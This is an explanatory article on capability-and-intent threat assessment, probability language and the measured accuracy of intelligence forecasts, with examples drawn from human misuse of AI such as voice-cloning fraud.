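# Forecasting which AI misuse happens: capability and intent assessment and its record

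## What is a capability and intent assessment?

A capability and intent assessment is a way of judging a threat by what an actor can do and what it wants to do. Intelligence agencies, armed forces and police forces use it to decide which states, groups or individuals deserve their attention. Capability covers the skill, money, tools and access that an actor has or can get. Intent means wanting to cause a particular harm enough to act on it. Together, they support a threat assessment, which is a judgement of who may cause the harm, by what means, and how likely they are to do so.

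The same method applies to AI misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm. A fraudster may clone a voice, a hacker may have a model write malicious software, and someone planning a poisoning may ask a chatbot for help. Each new model changes what such people can do, so public argument about misuse tends to focus on capability. The amount of harm also depends on who wants to cause it and which targets are vulnerable.

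### Singer's formula

Defence analysts have long repeated the adage that threat equals capability times intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traced it to a 1958 paper on disarmament by the American political scientist J. David Singer, who wrote it this way:

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

Singer wanted a way out of the Cold War arms race, and he concluded that states should hand their weapons to the United Nations for safekeeping. Under his formula, this would have worked by reducing estimated capability to zero.

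Nobody has a unit for intent, but rough scores from 0 to 1 show why it makes sense to multiply capability by intent rather than add them. A locksmith can open most houses in town (capability 0.9) but has no wish to rob any of them (intent 0). Adding the scores gives 0.9, which would make the locksmith a considerable threat, while multiplying them gives zero, which is the sensible answer. A resentful neighbour with no tools or skill also scores zero, because their capability is zero. A government can therefore remove a threat by removing either factor. Greenhough points out that the Cold War threat ended because the fall of the Soviet Union took away the intent, not because the weapons were lost.

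Singer's word "estimated" matters because his formula describes what an observer perceives. An observer who misreads the other side's wishes will see a threat where none exists or miss a real one. Multiplying the two factors literally is also a problem, because a new capability can create the wish to use it. The formula is still useful as a guard against arguing from one factor alone.

### Opportunity, and the difference between threat and risk

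An able and willing attacker also needs opportunity, meaning access to a target that is open to attack at the time. The UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), written for the public register of national risks, combines the attacker's intent and capability with the vulnerability of the likely targets into one percentage.

Attackers' opportunities change as they respond to defences. The US Department of Homeland Security calls this "threat shifting" in its risk lexicon (DHS 2010). If guards put barriers around one government building, an attacker may choose the unprotected one next door, wait for a better day, bring more resources or change the method. The barriers may still be worth having, because shifting can use up the attacker's time and money, risk exposing the plan, or redirect the attack to a less important target. However, it can also lead to a worse attack.

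Threat is only one part of risk. FEMA, the US federal disaster agency, teaches emergency managers that Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence in its training page *Definition of Risk*. DHS defines each term so that analysts can calculate with it. For a deliberate attack, threat is the likelihood that an adversary attempts it, taking both intent and capability into account. Vulnerability is the likelihood that the attack succeeds if attempted. Consequence is the resulting damage.

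Suppose analysts put the chance that a gang attacks a hospital's computers this year at 20 per cent, and the chance that such an attack succeeds at 25 per cent. The chance of a successful attack is 0.20 × 0.25, or 5 per cent. If a successful attack would cost the hospital £4 million, the expected loss is £200,000. The hospital can reduce the damage from a successful attack by keeping good backups, and the chance that an attack succeeds by fixing its software, without making the gang any less able or hostile.

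The US National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) endorses the ingredients of this scheme but calls risk only "a function of" threat, vulnerability and consequence, which is a weaker claim than calling it their product. DHS concedes that where people choose their actions, the probability of an event may depend on its consequences. Attackers, for example, often pick a target because of the damage they could do there.

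The British register rates likelihood and impact on separate scales. For likelihood, officials score the chance that a "reasonable worst-case scenario" happens at least once. This scenario is the worst plausible version of the event after they have discarded the very unlikely ones. The highest of the five likelihood bands starts at 25 per cent. Officials look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards but two years ahead for attacks because, as the UK Government explains in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), malicious threats can change much more quickly.

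### From a question to a key judgement

An assessment normally starts with a question from a customer, the official or commander who has a decision to make. The first question is often too vague to answer, so the UK Government's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* calls for analysts to refine it with the customer. For example, "Are cloned voices a danger to banks?" might become "How likely is it that criminals will use a cloned voice to steal more than £1 million from a British bank before the end of next year?" Customers can also ask about past events. Defence Intelligence, the analytical arm of the British defence ministry, calls an explanation of a past event "insight" and a prediction "foresight".

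Analysts then collect what they can, from secret reporting to academic papers and the news, and judge how much to trust it. American analysts must follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. They have to describe the age and completeness of their sources, the motives of the people behind them and the possibility of deliberate deception. They also have to separate what a source reported from what they assumed. If an argument depends on one assumption, they should state it and explain what changes if it is wrong.

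Analysts next consider rival explanations for the evidence. A jump in reported voice scams might mean that cloning software has become cheaper, but it might equally mean that a list of telephone numbers has leaked or that victims have become more willing to call the police. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the British office that sets standards for the profession, tells analysts to compare such hypotheses systematically and record that they have done so, especially where an improbable outcome would do great damage (PHIA, 2025).

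The assessment produces a short list of key judgements. PHIA wants each one to contain a hypothesis, a probability in words and a timeframe, so that events could prove it wrong. For example, in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks "unlikely to 2027". That judgement has all three parts, though people could disagree about which attacks count as "advanced". No event could contradict the claim that "criminals may use AI to attack banks", because it gives no probability or date.

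### Putting probability into words

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, President Kennedy asked the heads of the American armed services whether a force of Cuban exiles could bring down Fidel Castro. Among themselves they put the chance at about 30 per cent, but they wrote to the president that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy thought this meant the odds were good. The officer who drafted the report had expected readers to take "fair" as "not too good". Friedman, Baker and colleagues retell the story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* as a case of vague language leading to a strategic blunder.

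To prevent this, official scales called probability yardsticks tie words such as "likely" to ranges of probability. The current British scale is in PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), and the American one is in the ODNI directive.

| British term | Range | American term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% | Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
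| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% | Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | about 25–35% | Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to below 50% | Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | about 55–75% | Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | about 80–90% | Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to below 100% | Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

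The two scales look alike, but their differences can mislead readers. An analyst who gives an event a 40 per cent chance will write "unlikely" in Washington and "realistic possibility" in London. The British ranges have gaps between them, while the American ones meet at the edges. On either scale, an "unlikely" event still has a substantial chance of happening. If analysts use the British term accurately, roughly three in ten of the events they call unlikely will happen.

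PHIA says assessments do not simply give a number because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55 per cent would look more exact than it is. A writer in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, who has written and edited thousands of American assessments, reckons that only a tiny percentage used the official framework. Analysts use "likely" and "unlikely" all the time, but a reader cannot always assume that they mean the official range.

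### Probability and confidence

Many assessments also carry a confidence level of high, moderate or low. Probability is the chance that a statement is true, while confidence describes how sound the basis for that estimate is, and so how easily new information might change it. Friedman and colleagues illustrate the difference with a fair coin, which most people would say with high confidence has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. An analyst with one dubious source about a secret laboratory might also say 50 per cent, but with low confidence, and might soon revise the estimate.

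British analysts rate their confidence in a judgement by the information they have, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and volatile the subject is. The last of these matters for AI because even a judgement based on good evidence can be out of date within months.

Probability and confidence are distinct but not independent. The National Intelligence University (2024), which trains American intelligence staff, illustrates this with two invented countries in a 2019 paper later released under freedom-of-information law. An analyst can reasonably say with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow. But it makes no sense to say with low confidence that Sylvania will almost certainly invade, because such a weak basis can't justify near certainty.

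ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, but confusion between the two has persisted. In January 2017 American agencies judged that Vladimir Putin had interfered in the 2016 presidential election to help Donald Trump. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence in this judgement, while the National Security Agency had moderate confidence. Friedman and colleagues observe that the key judgements used none of the probability terms in the report's own glossary. Readers could not tell whether the agencies disagreed about how probable the claim was or only about how good the evidence was.

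### Five claims that are easy to confuse

Even a clear probability is of little use unless readers know which event it refers to. "AI will be used for fraud" could mean any of five things, and each requires different evidence.

1. The misuse is possible. A test can settle this without any criminal being involved.
2. Someone wants it. The evidence is what people say, plan or try to buy.
3. Someone tries it. Police files, company logs and victims' reports bear on this.
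4. Someone succeeds. The attacker gets the money, the access or the effect they were after.
5. It does harm on a scale that matters, by a standard that the forecaster ought to fix beforehand.

A hypothetical forecaster predicts in January that criminals will use cloned voices to drain town councils' pension funds within the year. By December, a researcher has copied a treasurer's voice from a short recording, members of a criminal forum have asked for the tool, and the police have logged twelve calls to councils. One clerk paid out £9,000, but no pension fund has lost a significant amount. The forecast was wrong because it was about large losses, even though a criminal did steal money with a cloned voice. If the forecaster had predicted only that somebody would steal money this way, the forecast would have been right, and the healthy pension funds would not have been evidence against it.

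A forecaster can be nearly certain that a misuse is possible and still think serious harm very improbable, because the harm depends on several further steps. Suppose the forecaster had been 90 per cent sure that the cloning would work and, given that, 80 per cent sure that someone would want to use it on councils. Suppose also that such a person had a 70 per cent chance of trying, an attempt had a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, and a success had a 10 per cent chance of causing serious losses. Multiplying these gives a probability of serious losses of about 2.5 per cent. People also try things that do not work, so an attempt does not prove capability.

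### Uplift and base rates

Uplift is how much more an actor can do with AI than with the other means available to them, such as search engines, textbooks, existing software and hired help. If a fraudster's calls succeed 2 per cent of the time without a cloned voice and 3 per cent of the time with one, the uplift is one percentage point, a 50 per cent increase. A fraudster who is already a gifted mimic might gain nothing. Showing that an AI system can do something harmful therefore does not, on its own, show that it adds much to the danger.

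A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. DHS notes that estimates for natural hazards typically draw on the frequency of past incidents. Counts of past cases can also be used for common crimes. If 20 of 400 councils lost money to telephone fraud last year, the base rate is 5 per cent, and a forecaster can start from that figure before asking what AI changes. With the same number of calls and the uplift just described, the figure for next year rises to about 7.5 per cent. If cloning also makes calls so cheap that criminals make twice as many, the figure approaches 15 per cent, and the extra calls contribute more to the increase than the higher success rate per call.

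Some of the most feared kinds of misuse have few or no past cases. DHS allows analysts to estimate the chance of such events using subjective probability, and gives terrorism as an example. A subjective probability is a personal degree of belief informed by whatever evidence exists. As cases accumulate, these estimates should move towards the observed frequency. Until then, the forecaster has to borrow a base rate from similar events. "Frauds that used cloned voices", "telephone frauds" and "crimes that used a new technology in its first five years" would each give a different starting figure.

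## How accurate are intelligence forecasts?

One forecast is not enough to judge an analyst's accuracy. If an analyst gives a coup a 70 per cent chance and no coup follows, the analyst may have misread the country, or the less likely outcome may have happened. Researchers therefore compare many forecasts with events. The most detailed record comes from Canada, where government analysts were far more accurate than earlier research on political experts would suggest. Other groups of analysts and officials have done much worse. How much to trust a forecast of AI misuse depends on why these results differ.

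### Scoring a forecast

A good set of forecasts has two qualities. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match the share of events that then happen. The Brier score, which began as a check on weather forecasts, captures both in one number. For each forecast, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and square it. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better:

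Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Suppose three analysts forecast which of ten governments will lose their elections. All three say the same five will probably lose and the other five will probably survive. Four of the first five lose, and so does one of the other five. The analysts differ only in the probabilities they state.

| Analyst | Chance of defeat, likely losers | Chance of defeat, likely survivors | Sum of squares | Brier score |
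|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 20% | 8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.60 | 0.16 |
| Ben | 60% | 40% | 8 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 2.00 | 0.20 |
| Carla | 100% | 0% | 8 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2.00 | 0.20 |

The three discriminate equally well, but only Anna is calibrated. Ben is underconfident, because he knows enough to give less cautious probabilities. Carla is overconfident, and here her error worsens her score exactly as much as Ben's worsens his. A fourth analyst who said 50 per cent every time would have been perfectly calibrated, because half of the governments lost, but would have scored 0.25 and given no indication of which governments were more likely to lose.

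Statisticians split the score into parts to show where the errors come from:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, which is also the score of someone who always quotes the base rate. Here it is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Discrimination is the average squared gap between the rate of events in each group of forecasts and the overall rate. Governments lost 80 per cent of the time in one group and 20 per cent in the other, each 0.3 away from the overall 0.5, so discrimination is 0.3², or 0.09. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual rate in each group, which is zero for Anna and 0.2², or 0.04, for Ben and Carla. Anna's score is therefore 0.25 − 0.09 + 0 = 0.16, and Ben and Carla each score 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.20.

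Some researchers add the squared errors for both outcomes, "happens" and "does not happen", which doubles the score. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a 2015 paper on a large forecasting tournament, uses this method, so its scores run from 0 to 2. A 75 per cent forecast that comes true scores 0.125 on this scale and 0.0625 on the one in the table, so readers need to check which scale each study uses before comparing scores.

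### The Canadian record

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from reports dated March 2005 to December 2011. The forecasts were made by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes for senior officials across the government. In internal drafts, the analysts gave each forecast one of nine probabilities from 0/10 to 10/10, but the finished reports expressed these only in words. One forecast gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war in the next six months. Two experts from outside the analysts' division later established what had happened. They both checked 50 of the forecasts and agreed on 90 per cent of those.

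The Canadian analysts' forecasts were correct in 94 per cent of cases, counting a forecast as correct if the event happened after they had put it above 50 per cent or did not happen after they had put it at 50 or below. A finer measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had received a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The analysts scored 0.940 overall, with senior analysts at 0.951 and junior ones at 0.909.

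The forecasts had a mean Brier score of 0.074, compared with 0.240 for someone who always quoted the base rate. In the formula above, the first score is 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074. Discrimination was 0.182 out of a possible 0.240, so the forecasts explained 76 per cent of the variation in outcomes.

Most of the remaining calibration error came from marked underconfidence. The correction that best fitted the analysts' record would have turned a forecast of 75 per cent into one of about 90. The analysts usually leaned clearly one way, rarely giving a probability between 40 and 60 per cent. They were more cautious when a question was hard or mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that this caution came from having to defend each forecast to managers and sceptical readers. They regard underconfidence as less harmful than overconfidence, which leads customers to rely on claims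 that will often prove wrong.

These scores leave out roughly a third of the reports' 2,315 unconditional forecasts (as opposed to explanations and "if X, then Y" statements), because the researchers could not mark them. About 16 per cent of the 2,315 used words such as "could" or "might", which the unit considered too vague to turn into a number. Of the forecasts with a number, about 20 per cent had no clear outcome, usually because the analyst had not defined the event precisely enough.

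Mandel and Barnes tested whether excluding unclear outcomes and vague forecasts had made the analysts look more accurate than they were. When they included the unclear outcomes, scored as 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, the Brier score worsened from 0.074 to 0.090. When they treated the vague forecasts as 50 per cent, it was 0.097. Both scores are still good, so the exclusions do not account for the analysts' accuracy.

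*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), a larger study, found similar accuracy and more vagueness. Mandel and Barnes tried to convert 3,622 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words into numbers, but 1,609 of them (44 per cent) were too imprecise. The other 2,013 showed very good discrimination and calibration, again with underconfidence.

The 2017 study also examined whether the analysts had simply answered easy questions. If they had, their most certain forecasts should have been the best at separating events that happened from those that didn't, and the key judgements at the front of a report, which cover more important matters, might have been worse than the rest. Neither was true. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because the analysts still chose which forecasts to write down.

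In *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) reviewed about a decade of this Canadian research and added a new analysis. The forecasts were highly accurate but significantly underconfident, whether or not the analysts had used numbers. However, much of the accuracy was lost if readers relied on their own understanding of words such as "likely", so an agency with skilled forecasters can still leave its customers badly informed.

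### Tetlock's experts and the Good Judgment Project

The Canadian results surprised people because of an earlier study of experts' political forecasts, published in 2005 by the American psychologist Philip Tetlock. The experts beat undergraduates but lost to the better statistical models. Mandel and Barnes recount that even the best experts' forecasts explained only about 20 per cent of the variation in outcomes, and that the experts tended to be overconfident. Experience made no difference to their accuracy.

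Tetlock doubted that the two groups were comparable. In *Judging political judgment* (2014), he and Barbara Mellers pointed out that his experts did worst when questions were long-range, often five years ahead or more, and when they held strong theories and did not feel accountable. Of the Canadian forecasts, 96 per cent covered less than a year and 59 per cent less than six months. More than half earned a nearly perfect score of 0 or 0.01. Outside experts had rated 55 per cent of the questions as "harder", but they did so after the outcomes were known, and much of history looks obvious in hindsight.

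A question can also look easy because of luck. Tetlock and Mellers imagine a forecast about a deadly clash between China and Japan in the East China Sea by a certain date. If the date passes without a clash, an analyst who said 5 per cent gets a better score than one who said 30 per cent. Yet one nervous junior officer could have started a clash, so the analyst with the worse score may have understood the danger better.

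Tetlock and Mellers had by then built their own test, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a four-year tournament run by IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency. Its best teams achieved Brier scores similar to the Canadian analysts' over similar time frames. The Canadian result is therefore repeatable, and people can reach that level on short-term questions without secret information. As a whole, though, the volunteers were moderately overconfident. Events they called 95 per cent likely happened closer to 85 per cent of the time.

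The project became famous for another claim, that its top forecasters were 30 per cent better than intelligence analysts who could read intercepted messages. The claim goes back to a Washington Post column of November 2013. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, have since reported a comparison on 139 questions between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. The project's best method was 34.7 per cent more accurate than a prediction market inside the American intelligence community. Fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when the column appeared, so its figure may have come from elsewhere.

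That comparison was between two ways of combining opinions. The project used an algorithm to combine forecasts from many volunteers, both ordinary and elite, while the agencies relied on market prices. Nobody compared an individual top forecaster with an individual analyst. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Leech and Yagudin, 2022) reviewed the wider literature and found strong evidence that top forecasters beat the general public and simple models, but no robust evidence that they beat analysts with classified information.

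### American reports against a prediction market

The most direct test of American intelligence reports used the same internal market. Staff across the agencies bought and sold shares in possible events using points instead of money, and the price of a share served as the group's probability. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) took 99 forecasts from 41 reports and posed them as questions on the market. The reports dated from October 2012 to May 2014 and represented the agreed views of leading experts from several agencies.

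Because the reports gave their forecasts in words, Stastny and Lehner asked five experienced analysts to read them and write down the probability that each report implied. These numbers missed the outcome by 42 percentage points on average, against 30 for the market. Newer information did not seem to explain the market's lead. Traders saw the questions at least 13 days after the report came out, but their advantage was largest when this delay was shortest and almost vanished when it exceeded 50 days.

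The reports and the market both overestimated the chance of change. Readers thought the reports gave 24 of the events a probability of 60 to 80 per cent, and eight of those happened. The market gave 15 events a probability in that range, and four happened. Across the whole calibration table, about 18 of the 99 events happened. Someone who knew that rate beforehand and gave every event an 18 per cent chance would have had a Brier score of about 0.15, better than the market's 0.188 or the reports' 0.252. David Mandel, of the Canadian studies, later calculated the market's and the reports' scores from the same data.

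*Too soon to tell* (Mandel, 2019) argued that the test could not show that the market was better than the reports. Each reader had given a personal forecast just before estimating what the report implied, and may not have been able to put that forecast aside. The personal forecasts and the estimates correlated at 0.52. Some correlation is expected because both concern the same events, so this alone does not prove that the readers projected their own views onto the reports.

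Mandel's other finding casts more doubt on the idea that the result showed the wisdom of the crowd. Working alone, the readers scored 0.194 on their own first forecasts, almost as good as the market (lower is better). After reading the reports they scored 0.150, slightly better than the market. They did badly only when they had to guess what someone else had meant. Mandel recommends a trial in which analysts and the market answer the same questions directly.

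The experiment does show how vague the reports were, with some too vague to really count as forecasts. For 83 of the questions, two or more professionals read the same report, and on 22 of those their estimates were at least 50 percentage points apart (the gap between 20 and 70 per cent, for example).

American reports did better in another study. In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) used a similar method on 144 forecasts from ten public documents, including the declassified key judgements of two American intelligence estimates. Readers inferred a probability of about 80 per cent for 34 of the events, and 28 of those happened. But one expert judged a forecast about the "major driver" of violence in Iraq false, while another could not work out what it meant.

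### Overconfident officials

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman found a much stronger bias than the Canadian one, in the opposite direction. He surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO members and partner countries, all taking courses at one of four defence colleges. They made 63,130 judgements. Some were forecasts, but most concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

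When the officials gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true 57 per cent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering "50 per cent" every time. The statements they thought more probable were more often true, but they lost the benefit of this knowledge by claiming too much certainty. Friedman calculates that 96 per cent of them would have scored better if they had made every answer less extreme.

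The officials also tended to give too high a probability to whatever the question proposed. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100 per cent, but across 280 questions of this kind they added up to 110 per cent. An official asked only "Will terrorists use AI to build a weapon?" may therefore give a higher probability than one who is also asked how likely they are to use something else, or nothing.

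Several differences could explain why these officials were so overconfident and the Canadian analysts so cautious. The officials answered 30 to 40 questions in one sitting, outside their own specialities and with nothing at stake. The Canadians wrote about regions they had studied for years, consulted colleagues, and had a manager who could challenge them. They also had more say over what to forecast and could skip questions they had nothing useful to say about, while the officials had to answer whatever the researcher asked.

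Friedman accepts that he measured intuition, which is only the first step in a considered assessment. An agency's procedures could then correct the officials' overconfidence or make it worse, since groups can reinforce their members' errors. The format of the questions is less likely to explain the overconfidence, because the officials were overconfident in words as well as numbers. They were also more overconfident about the future than about the present. Reading about the bias for two minutes reduced it, so it does not seem to be permanent.

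Dutch trainees fall between the two groups. *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts* (Manger and van der Weide, 2025) scored 105 forecasts from a four-week course for military intelligence analysts. The trainees used only open sources, and their forecasts explained 24 per cent of the variation in outcomes, compared with 76 per cent in Canada. They were much better at predicting what would not happen than what would. Their mean Brier score was 0.185, hardly better than the score of about 0.19 they would have got by always forecasting the base rate.

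### From states to AI misuse

None of these samples consists of forecasts about AI misuse, and they resemble forecasts of some kinds of misuse more than others. A police analyst estimating how many companies will lose money to voice-cloning fraud in the next six months has a short horizon and plenty of past cases, the conditions in which the Canadians and the best volunteers did well. An analyst estimating whether anyone will use AI to kill thousands of people in the next ten years has neither advantage.

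The Canadian score is weak evidence of how well analysts forecast rare events. An uncertainty term of 0.240 means that either about 40 or about 60 per cent of the forecast events happened. Some of these "events" were statements that something would *not* happen, so the analysts also earned credit for predicting that things would stay the same. For much rarer events, the Brier score barely distinguishes good forecasters from bad ones. Suppose that one of a hundred feared attacks takes place. A forecaster who gave each a 1 per cent chance scores 0.0099, and one who declared all of them impossible scores 0.0100. Tetlock and Mellers make the same point with the example of an analyst whose only mistake is about World War III.

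Forecasting is harder over longer horizons. Horowitz and Tetlock, in an article quoted by The Monkey Cage (2012), a political science blog, wrote that at five years most experts are "only marginally better than dart-throwing chimps". Experts may do better on some subjects. In *Long range subjective probability*, Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years about things that seldom change. Specialists beat generalists on which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not on which borders would move. Friedman also cites Nicholas Miller's study of American intelligence estimates, which found that 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. Expertise about dangerous technology can therefore improve forecasts, at least where governments are the actors and the technology is decades old.

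There is less evidence on the accuracy of forecasts about new technology. A researcher at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, commissioned a study of old long-range forecasts and found it hard to learn from the results, partly because so many of the forecasts were too vague to score. The Canadian analysts mostly followed governments and organised groups whose habits they knew, whereas a fraudster or lone attacker who misuses AI may be unknown to everyone until the crime, and may use a model that did not exist when the analyst wrote the forecast.

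Most agencies do not track the accuracy of their forecasts, Mandel and Irwin report, although they could find out how well they do on such questions. Analysts have told Lehner and colleagues that scoring is impossible or undesirable. One of their objections, which applies especially to misuse, is that a warning may lead someone to prevent the attack, making the forecast look wrong. This is a good reason not to judge an analyst on one warning, but an agency can still keep score by recording known interventions and looking at the whole set of forecasts. Until agencies do so, an official who reads that an AI-assisted attack is "unlikely" usually cannot find out how often events that agency calls unlikely happen.

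## Do the techniques analysts are taught make them more accurate?

Agencies teach analysts structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures, such as listing rival hypotheses, meant to reduce errors of judgement. The best-known technique has not made people more accurate in any recent controlled test, and researchers have barely tested several of the others. Giving analysts short lessons in probability, stating forecasts as numbers instead of words, averaging forecasts and correcting them statistically have all done better, though some of the gains are small.

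### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, devised the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or favour evidence for what one already believes. An analyst using ACH to explain the jump in reported voice scams described earlier would list the possible explanations across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side. The analyst would then take each piece of evidence in turn and rate how well it fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).

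| Evidence | Cloning is cheaper | A list of numbers leaked | Victims report more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports have doubled | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Most new victims use one phone company | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Recorded calls contain no more cloned voices than last year | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| The phone company has found no break-in | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Reports of other frauds are flat | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| **Sum of negative ratings** | **−3** | **−1** | **−2** |

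The first row fits every explanation equally well, so the analyst can delete it. The analyst then adds up only the negative ratings and treats the explanation with the least evidence against it, here the leak, as the most likely. Finally, the analyst checks whether reading a few items differently would change the result, reports the conclusion, and lists future events that would confirm or contradict it.

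Ignoring the positive ratings is the most disputed part of the method. If the phone company's finding deserved −2 instead of −1, the leak hypothesis would tie with "victims report more", even though the second row strongly favours a leak. In probability theory, the weight of evidence depends on how much more likely it is under one hypothesis than another, so support matters as much as conflict. ACH also gives no guidance on base rates.

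Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the method (ACH) on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half of them, chosen at random, learned ACH in a half-day session before the experiment, and the rest learned it afterwards. Each analyst had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. If the traits are independent, the man had a 46 per cent chance of belonging to the Conda tribe and a 31 per cent chance of belonging to the next most likely tribe.

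Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH chose the Conda, as did eight of the 24 controls who gave an answer, and both results are only a little better than guessing. ACH did change how the analysts worked. Twenty of the 25 considered how well each item of evidence separated the hypotheses, compared with eight of the 25 controls. But only three of the ACH group used the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 13 controls, although the largest tribe was nine times the size of the smallest. Only five of the ACH group followed the rule of counting only negative evidence, so the experiment tested ACH as analysts use it rather than as the manual describes it.

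Afterwards the analysts gave a probability for each of the four tribes. These should have added up to 100 per cent, but on average they added up to 154 per cent in the control group and 177 per cent in the ACH group. The average error was 21 percentage points in the control group and 26 in the ACH group. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) cites this experiment as evidence that ACH can make judgements worse. But with only 50 analysts, differences this large could easily be due to chance.

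Real evidence rarely comes as exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 Canadian graduates six criminal cases in which the evidence used words such as "likely" and came from informants of varying reliability. The cases had no known right answer, so the researchers measured whether people's judgements were logically consistent. The group using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) did no better than the control group. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a method based on Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating a probability with new evidence. ACH users were no more accurate than a control group, and they tended to count two clues that always occurred together as independent evidence.

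There is some evidence that ACH reduces confirmation bias, but not in professionals. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, an early experiment with 24 people, it helped only those with no professional experience of analysis, partly because the professionals showed less bias to begin with. A later test by Martha Whitesmith found no significant effect on confirmation bias or on the tendency to weigh evidence differently depending on when it arrives, but the test was small and could have missed a moderate benefit. Her sample was 7 British intelligence staff and 39 university staff and students, according to a reader's notes on the annotation website Hypothesis (2024).

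Those notes are on a review of seven papers about ACH, none of which showed an overall benefit. David Mandel, who worked on the Canadian accuracy studies, co-wrote four of the seven, but other researchers wrote the papers on Whitesmith's test and on a test of 191 people at Dutch and Belgian law faculties. Robert Folker, an American air force sergeant, got a more favourable result in an older paper that is not among the seven. His 2000 comparison found that ACH had a significant advantage over less formal approaches, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006).

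The reader who made the notes suggests that Heuer's ideas may have spread so widely that analysts in the control groups already benefit from them. This could explain why the groups differ so little, but it would mean that teaching the full procedure now adds little.

### Indicators, assumptions and red teams

Warning indicators are events that analysts expect to see before an attack and decide in advance to watch for. For example, an analyst judging whether criminals are about to target town councils with cloned voices might watch criminal forums for people seeking recordings of council treasurers.

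An indicator is useful only if it appears more often before attacks than at other times. Suppose the chance of an attack next month is 10 per cent. If general talk about voice cloning precedes 80 per cent of attacks but also appears in 60 per cent of quiet months, seeing it raises the chance only to about 13 per cent. Requests for treasurers' recordings could be a much stronger warning even if they precede fewer attacks. If they precede 40 per cent of attacks but appear in only 2 per cent of quiet months, seeing one raises the chance to about 69 per cent.

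There seems to be no good controlled test of whether lists of indicators improve forecasts, but the tribe experiment showed that analysts find it hard to choose useful indicators. Eighteen of the ACH users suggested 68 indicators between them, and 27 of these could have either supported or undermined their conclusion, depending on the circumstances.

In a key assumptions check, analysts write down what their argument takes for granted and ask what would follow if each assumption were wrong. Instruction can get people to do something like this. Dhami and colleagues found that 15 of 25 ACH users tested whether their conclusion would survive a change in assumptions, compared with one of 25 controls. The ACH users were still no more accurate than the controls, but they were also following the rest of ACH, so the experiment can't show what an assumptions check would do by itself.

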